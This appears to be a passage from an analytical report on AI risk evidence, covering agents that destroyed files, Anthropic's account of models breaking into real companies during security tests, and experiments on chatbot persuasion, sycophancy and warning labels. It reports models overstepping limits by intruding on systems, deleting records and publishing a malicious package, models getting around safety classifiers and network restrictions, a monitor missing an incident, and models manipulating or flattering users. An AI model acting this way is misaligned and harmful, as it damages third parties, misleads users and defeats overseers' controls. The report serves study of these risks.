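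The same month, Google's Gemini CLI, an agent that works through typed commands, destroyed files belonging to a product manager, Anuraag Gupta. By his account, he had asked it to move them into a new folder. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent continued as if it had worked. Each file it moved then took the missing folder's name and overwrote the previous one.

A developer would have had no reason to refuse either user access. It would have helped to have a backup, a separate copy to work on, or software that checked whether each command had worked before allowing the next. These deployment restrictions protect a beginner and a certified expert equally well. The two cases don't show how often such losses happen, since many users probably restore a backup and never report the problem.

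### Authorised tests that reached real companies

The clearest examples of recklessness come from people almost any access scheme would approve. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) examines four cases in which its models broke into real organisations' systems during security tests. All four tests came from the same outside contractor. In each, the model was told to get hidden information from a fictional target and that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had given it access.

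- Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the main public library of Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model went on to enter a security company's database.
- Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target, copied user data in bulk and deleted records.
- An internal research model broke into other parties' accounts but stopped when it recognised that they were real.
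- An early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it failed to abort its task.

Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models often wrote in their reasoning that the internet was a simulation. After a longer investigation, it concluded that the models had also behaved badly by interpreting evidence in whatever way let them continue, which it calls biased reasoning, and by persisting with the task even when this could cause harm.

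To test this, Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 from points partway through the incident and changed the evidence it saw. When the signs of a real network were clearer, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly carried on. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic also showed individual results from the incident, without the earlier context, to separate copies of Mythos 5, which were much more likely to identify a real system.

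Opus 4.7 had a different weakness. In its reasoning, the model identified the company as real but treated it as part of the exercise. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. The original instructions did not list which systems it was allowed to touch, so a clearer assignment might have prevented some of the damage, though it would probably have helped less with Mythos 5.

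In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is cautious about these figures because the newer models acted only after stating, correctly this time, that the environment was simulated. Anthropic found no single cause in its training, although adding more training on good behaviour reduced the biased reasoning.

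Meta and Google have confirmed incidents similar to OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face, in which their models entered real companies' systems during tests, as CNN and The Indian Express reported in August and September 2026. Faulty isolation does not explain every case. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an incident at AISI in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet after testers had deliberately given it access.

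Vetting users can make this kind of harm more likely. Anthropic calculated that the cybersecurity safeguards on Fable 5 would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth, but the testers were working without them, as security testing often requires. Verification programmes also relax safeguards for the experts they approve. A trusted penetration tester may therefore have a more capable agent than a hobbyist, with less protection against its reckless actions.

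A developer could reduce this danger by separating permission to write exploits from permission to reach other systems. An approved tester might have the agent write exploits, but only in a sandbox that could reach only the systems under test. Anthropic thinks the four incidents would not have happened if the contractor had isolated the exercises as intended. Monitoring is a less certain protection. One of Anthropic's newer monitors, which reads a model's reasoning afterward, missed the Mythos 5 incident because that reasoning led it to classify the targets as simulated.

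Anthropic considers behaviour this serious unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to attack anything, but milder versions do occur. When Anthropic's staff used Opus 5, the model occasionally tried to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions to finish a task. An early version that had been logged out of a service tried to get back in by guessing common passwords. Such behaviour appeared in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of the responses Anthropic monitored, but a company whose agents produced a million responses a day could still see dozens of attempts daily.

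### A test already under way

Moonshot's release of Kimi K3.1 Pro offers a chance to see how much harm the restrictions were preventing. If investigators find many more successful attacks requiring Mythos-level skill after November 2026 than before, and trace them to open-weight models, the restrictions had probably been preventing some of these attacks. If the number of attacks hardly changes, critics will have a stronger case that the blocked requests mattered less than Anthropic thought.

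A year without visible disasters would still have several possible explanations. 80,000 Hours' *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?* lists some for the lack of them so far: the safeguards may be working, attackers may be slow to change their habits, or most break-ins may not have become known. Repairs made during the restricted period could also keep attacks down, which would count in favour of gating.

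Public counts of newly disclosed flaws can't settle the matter either. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) suggests that AI's cyber risks began to materialise in October, with a wave of critical flaws that people called "Black October". But defenders also disclose more flaws when they search harder. Investigators would need to record which flaws attackers used, which model helped them, and whether a fix was already available.

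Glasswing's partners could help by publishing how many flaws they have repaired in their own products and how long customers took to install the updates. The delay was worthwhile if most users were protected before November. Otherwise, the next restricted release should come with more money for maintainers and a firm plan for distributing repairs.

Developers could settle the question about mistakes and recklessness more easily by comparing how often verified and unverified users' agents delete data or enter systems without permission, on similar tasks and with the same safeguards. If the rates are about equal, as these cases suggest they would be, a verified user's agent needs the same backups and network limits as anyone else's.

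## Do warnings protect people? Evidence from persuasion

Suppose a man asks a chatbot whether to take a cholesterol-lowering drug. It gives him ten reasons in favour, and he decides to take it. If the reasons are true and the drug suits him, the chatbot has done what a good doctor would do. If the manufacturer paid for the answer and three of the reasons are false, the chatbot has deceived him. It used the same skill in both cases and did not malfunction in either.

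Supporters of warnings want to prepare people for AI persuasion rather than make the AI less persuasive. People who know that they are talking to a machine, or that a company is paying for its advice, can be more sceptical. Critics expect people to read and believe the warning but be persuaded anyway. Researchers can test this by warning some people and not others, then measuring how much a chatbot changes each group's views.

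### Persuasion and manipulation

People usually distinguish manipulation from honest persuasion by its false claims, hidden aims or exploitation of weakness. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) define manipulation as influence that deliberately bypasses a person's capacity to reason. They regard it as harmful even when it fails, whereas the EU's ban requires actual or likely significant harm.

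None of the three signs is easy to turn into a test. A fact-checker can catch a false claim, but a chatbot can also mislead by giving every true reason for a drug and none against it. A hidden aim may not show in the chatbot's words, so an auditor would need to see its instructions. Even those may not be enough, because training can give a model a bias that no instruction mentions. A test for exploiting weakness could also flag a doctor who tells a smoker that he may not live to see his grandchildren, which appeals to fear and guilt but which most people would approve of.

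Akbulut and colleagues tried to measure both manipulative tactics and their effects. In nine studies, 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India considered a policy, an investment or a food supplement. Some discussed it with Gemini 3 Pro, and others read one-sided information cards. The researchers also used software to check the policy conversations for eight tactics, such as false urgency and appeals to fear. At least one appeared in 30.3% of the model's responses when they told it to use them, and in 8.8% when they gave it only a hidden goal.

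Yet the two versions were about equally persuasive on policy, and both changed more minds than the cards. So a count of tactics can describe a model's behavior without reliably predicting how much it influences people. Test results on one subject may not apply to another either. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) reports that how models rank on manipulation changes from task to task.

### More facts and more false ones

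In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) collected 76,977 responses from British adults in three experiments. Participants rated their agreement with a political position, discussed it with one of 19 models for up to ten turns, and rated their agreement again. The researchers varied the models' size, training and instructions, and the information they had about the participant. They used AI tools, validated against professional fact-checkers, to rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims the models made.

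The average set-up moved opinions by 9.4 points on a 100-point scale. Telling a model to use facts and evidence worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. Personal information about the participant added less than half a point.

The models' claims were 81% accurate overall, but most of the changes that made a model more persuasive also made it less accurate.

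| Change | Persuasion | Share of claims that were accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Using the March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | +3.5 points | −12.5 points |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | +2.3 points on average | −16 points for the March 2025 GPT-4o |
| Choosing the replies that a second model predicts will persuade (open-source models) | +2.3 points | −2.2 points |
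| Training on earlier successful conversations (open-source models) | No significant change | +4.9 points |

Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the most persuasive combination would move opinions by 15.9 points. It made 22.1 checkable claims per conversation, of which 29.7% were inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16.0% on average. The number of false claims per conversation therefore rises from

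5.6 × 0.160 ≈ 0.9 to 22.1 × 0.297 ≈ 6.6

The persuasion does not seem to have come from the falsehoods. When the researchers told one model to invent facts, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," co-author David Rand told Science News for *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. Encouragingly, a developer might be able to make a model more truthful without making it worse at teaching or health advice. But the model would still be very persuasive and could argue for one side using only true claims.

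### Voters who knew what was coming

*Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) tested chatbots on voters in the 2024 American presidential election and the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections. Each chatbot argued for one of the two leading candidates. In the United States, a conversation of about six minutes moved support by nearly four points on a 100-point scale, according to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions*. Rand, who also worked on this study, gave Scientific American a lower figure of a couple of percentage points, but considered it substantially larger than the effect of campaign advertisements.

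The effects were larger among about 1,500 Canadians and 2,100 Poles. They were larger still for a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelic drugs, where support among sceptics rose by nearly 15 points. PsyPost reports that the chatbots' effect fell by more than half when the researchers stopped them from using facts and evidence. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, add that the chatbots were less factually accurate when they supported right-wing positions.

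The participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, but this did not make them immune (Nature Asia, 2025). However, the researchers did not compare them with people who had not been warned, so the warning may still have weakened the AI's effect.

In another 2025 experiment, *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* by Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 900 people debated either a person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had details such as the participant's age and politics, the odds that the participant moved towards its side were about 81% higher than in debates between people. Without those details, it had no reliable advantage over human opponents. The British experiments, which were far larger, found only a tiny benefit from personal information, which seems to conflict with this result. The 81% figure is imprecise, since the data are compatible with anything from 26% to 161%. Personal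 details may help in some debates, but the British results are a better guide to their average effect.

### Better than the experts, but not for long

Newer models are more persuasive than skilled people. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared models including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 with several groups of people, including elite debaters and professional canvassers. The debaters, four of them world champions, chose the topics, were paid to prepare for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points, the canvassers moved them by 6.9, and the AI models moved them by about 14.

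The models' advantage came mainly from speed and volume. They wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the models to human length and speed, the models lost their advantage over specially coached debaters.

A developer could use the same restriction as a safeguard by making a chatbot give shorter, slower answers to political questions. This would reduce the chatbot's influence without anyone having to judge its motives. However, participants also felt they learned less from the slower version, so the restriction would probably make a chatbot worse at teaching.

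After five to ten months, the AI's persuasive effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to a level indistinguishable from zero. Even a short-lived effect can do damage if the person votes or pays the next day. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) found that conversations with AI raised the share of people signing real petitions by 19.7 percentage points. It found no sign that the conversations that changed opinions most also changed behaviour most, so opinion surveys alone may not show what people go on to do.

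Participants were also bad at noticing false claims. In the comparison with experts, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no relation to whether participants felt the persuader had lied. A warning to watch for falsehoods would rely on people spotting them, which these participants had largely failed to do.

### Eight weeks with a biased assistant

In all these experiments, people had agreed to talk about the chosen subject. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when a chatbot has to wait for a chance to persuade. They built a general-purpose assistant, had registered voters in three American states use it for four weeks, and then divided 3,160 of those voters into groups.

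For the next eight weeks, one group's assistant was secretly instructed to argue against each user's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone), but only when the subject fitted the conversation. Everyone else had an ordinary assistant, and at the end some of them had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

The eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while the one open conversation moved them by 0.36. In a vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, these effects would mean shifts of about 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively, though the 1-point estimate is too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

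The assistant rarely had an opening to raise basic income. It did so in about 3.4% of conversations, and four in ten users in the group never encountered the subject, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to the platform partway through. But rarity explains only part of the difference. Velez and colleagues estimated an effect of 0.068 standard deviations on users who received the argument, less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. A passing remark is probably much weaker than a sustained argument.

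Hidden persuasion also had a commercial drawback, because users of the biased assistant rated it as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it. A company could persuade more forcefully or train the bias into the model, but users and outside auditors might then notice the bias more easily.

This is good evidence that a few secret instructions could not easily swing an election, but it is less reassuring about subjects on which people ask for advice. In one week of September 2026, only about 0.51% of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting, according to Anthropic figures that Velez and colleagues cite. By contrast, 30% to 45% of American consumers already use generative AI to research and compare products, and people who use a shopping assistant have already raised the subject of what to buy.

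In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 frequent readers chose an e-book through a search page or a chatbot. The researchers had randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored. The table shows how often people chose a sponsored book and how accurately they could later name the books the system had promoted.

| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in naming promoted books |
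|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade subtly and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The chatbot's arguments made far more difference than the order of the books. An e-book is a small purchase, and a sponsored one may suit the reader, but the same method could steer someone towards an expensive loan.

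### Labels that people believe and ignore

The simplest warning tells people that they are dealing with AI, as some laws now require. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about one of four policies. Some participants were told that an AI expert had written it, others that a human expert had, and the rest saw no label. The messages raised support by 9.74 points on average. Nearly 95% of those who saw a label believed it, but the labels did not significantly change how persuasive the messages were.

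People may think less of an AI author and still follow its advice. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of earlier research, describes an experiment in which people rated a source as less competent after learning that it was AI, but were just as willing to use its advice. In another experiment, people judged arguments less persuasive when they were labelled as written by AI, but such judgements do not measure whether people's opinions changed.

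Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, compared an AI label with a fuller warning. They had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies, chosen because people's views on them had been relatively easy to change. The chatbot moved opinions by 12.6 points without a label and by 13.1 points with a prominent AI label. Almost everyone recognised the chatbot as AI even without the label, so the label gave them little new information.

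A third group saw the same label together with the chatbot's actual instructions, including the position it would argue for, its method and the order to conceal its aim. The shift in this group fell by about half, to 6.3 points. These participants wrote slightly more messages than those who saw no label, so they had not simply stopped listening. They also thought worse of the campaign behind the chatbot.

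This is the best evidence that a warning can protect people, and it suggests that regulators should require campaigns and advertisers to reveal what they have told a chatbot to do. The effect may weaken as people get used to such notices. Fraudsters will lie in the notice or leave it out, so the rule would mainly affect organisations that obey the law.

The shopping experiment suggests that a vaguer commercial warning does much less to protect people. With the warning and "Sponsored" labels, Salvi and colleagues measured a drop of less than six points, which was not statistically significant. Many readers may not have cared who paid for the promotion as long as they liked the book.

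### When nobody has an aim to disclose

A chatbot can also influence people by flattering them, even if no one has instructed it to. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) studied this in conversations resembling everyday use in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*. They had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict in their lives, such as leaving someone out, with a chatbot that treated their behaviour as reasonable. Some participants saw no banner, some saw one saying that the chatbot was AI, and the rest saw a warning that it "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong". For some of those who saw the warning, it also mentioned harm to relationships and well-being.

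The two stronger warnings lowered trust by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations. But the warnings did not significantly reduce people's belief that they had been in the right, or increase their willingness to apologise or make amends. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that such warnings may offer a false sense of protection.

Their numbers are less decisive than this suggests. The warnings reduced people's belief that they were right by an estimated 0.08 to 0.09 standard deviations, and the margin of error allows for a reduction of up to about 0.2. So the experiment rules out a large benefit, but not a small one similar in size to the loss of trust. Even with a small benefit, warnings would be a poor substitute for a chatbot that asks how the other person sees the conflict.

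Training people beforehand might work better than a warning banner, but the findings so far are mixed. Orchinik and Rand report in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) that a brief lesson helped. Puppart and Aru found no such benefit for a different problem in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (2025). A lesson about political persuasion may not help someone spot a wrong answer.

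### What developers do about persuasion

OpenAI listed persuasion as a dangerous capability in the first version of its Preparedness Framework, in 2023, and removed it in April 2025. The framework concentrates on severe harms such as mass deaths, and OpenAI decided to deal with persuasion through its Model Spec (which describes how its models should behave), a ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Stelling and colleagues found that developers have sometimes weakened their frameworks without clearly justifying the change, though OpenAI did give a reason for this one.

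Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. Its threshold covers models that someone could misuse to substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, causing severe harm at scale. In their experiments, Akbulut and colleagues extend the tests Google published for Gemini 3 Pro under this framework. They argue that developers should measure manipulation even when it does little harm to each person, because small harms to many people may add up to a large one.

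OpenAI's choice is defensible for a framework about catastrophes, especially since most of the measured effects fade within months. But a ban on campaigning does not measure how persuasive a new model is, and OpenAI can investigate misuse only after it begins, while Google DeepMind's approach produces evidence earlier. Neither policy would necessarily help the man with the cholesterol question, whose conversation involves no political campaign and no harm on a severe scale.

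Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 describes how the company tests whether its models can run a propaganda campaign. The model had to obtain accounts, post messages and cope with bans on simulated social media platforms over several simulated weeks. In one scenario it had to discourage a candidate's supporters from voting, and in the other it had to inflame divisions within a country. Anthropic ran each scenario eight times at its hardest level, using a version of the model trained less to refuse harmful requests.

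That version of Opus 5 had median scores of 23.5 out of 32 for voter suppression and 26.0 for polarisation, compared with 21.0 and 24.0 for the corresponding version of Opus 4.8. Anthropic judged that Opus 5 would still need substantial human direction in a real campaign. The released model, with its full training, refused both tasks.

The scores are hard to interpret because Anthropic did not say what score would indicate a capable autonomous campaigner. The test also had no human audience, so it measured how well the model managed a campaign, not whether its posts would change anyone's mind. The refusals help against a propagandist who depends on Anthropic's hosted models, but not against one with an open-weight model. In the British experiments, selecting the most promising replies made a small open-source model about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

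Refusals also don't protect users whose requests are innocent. Refusing to answer someone who asks about a tax proposal, a diet or a quarrel with a sister would only deprive them of help. A good answer is what protects them. Anthropic found that Opus 5 acknowledged opposing views in 75.8% of its answers to politically charged prompts in the Claude app, up from 59.5% for Opus 4.8. That is a useful improvement in ordinary conversation, but it does not show whether readers ended up with better-founded opinions.

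### A fair test of a warning

A warning should make people more resistant to bad advice than to good advice. Most experiments measure only how far opinions move, so a warning that makes people distrust everything looks like a success. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, disclosing the instructions appeared to weaken persuasion on all 60 issues, whatever the merits of the policy.

Suppose a chatbot gives 900 good recommendations and 100 bad ones, and people follow 60% of both. A warning that halves this rate prevents 30 bad decisions and 270 good ones. The warning helps overall only if an average bad decision is more than nine times as harmful as an average good one is beneficial. That may be true when the risk is investment fraud, but probably not when people are choosing a book.

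The most useful trial would take place in a real product where people already ask for advice about health, money or shopping. Researchers would randomly give users no warning, a plain AI label, or a notice saying who is paying and what the chatbot has been told to promote. They would check the chatbot's claims, follow users for at least six months to see whether the notice lost its effect, and have independent experts judge whether users made decisions that suited them. Developers would also need to let outsiders regularly ask their chatbots the same questions, to detect hidden changes in the answers.

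Supporters of warnings should abandon them if users given the fullest warning make the same bad decisions as everyone else, or reject good advice as often as bad. Critics should reconsider if people who know the chatbot's instructions keep following its good advice and still reject its bad advice months later.
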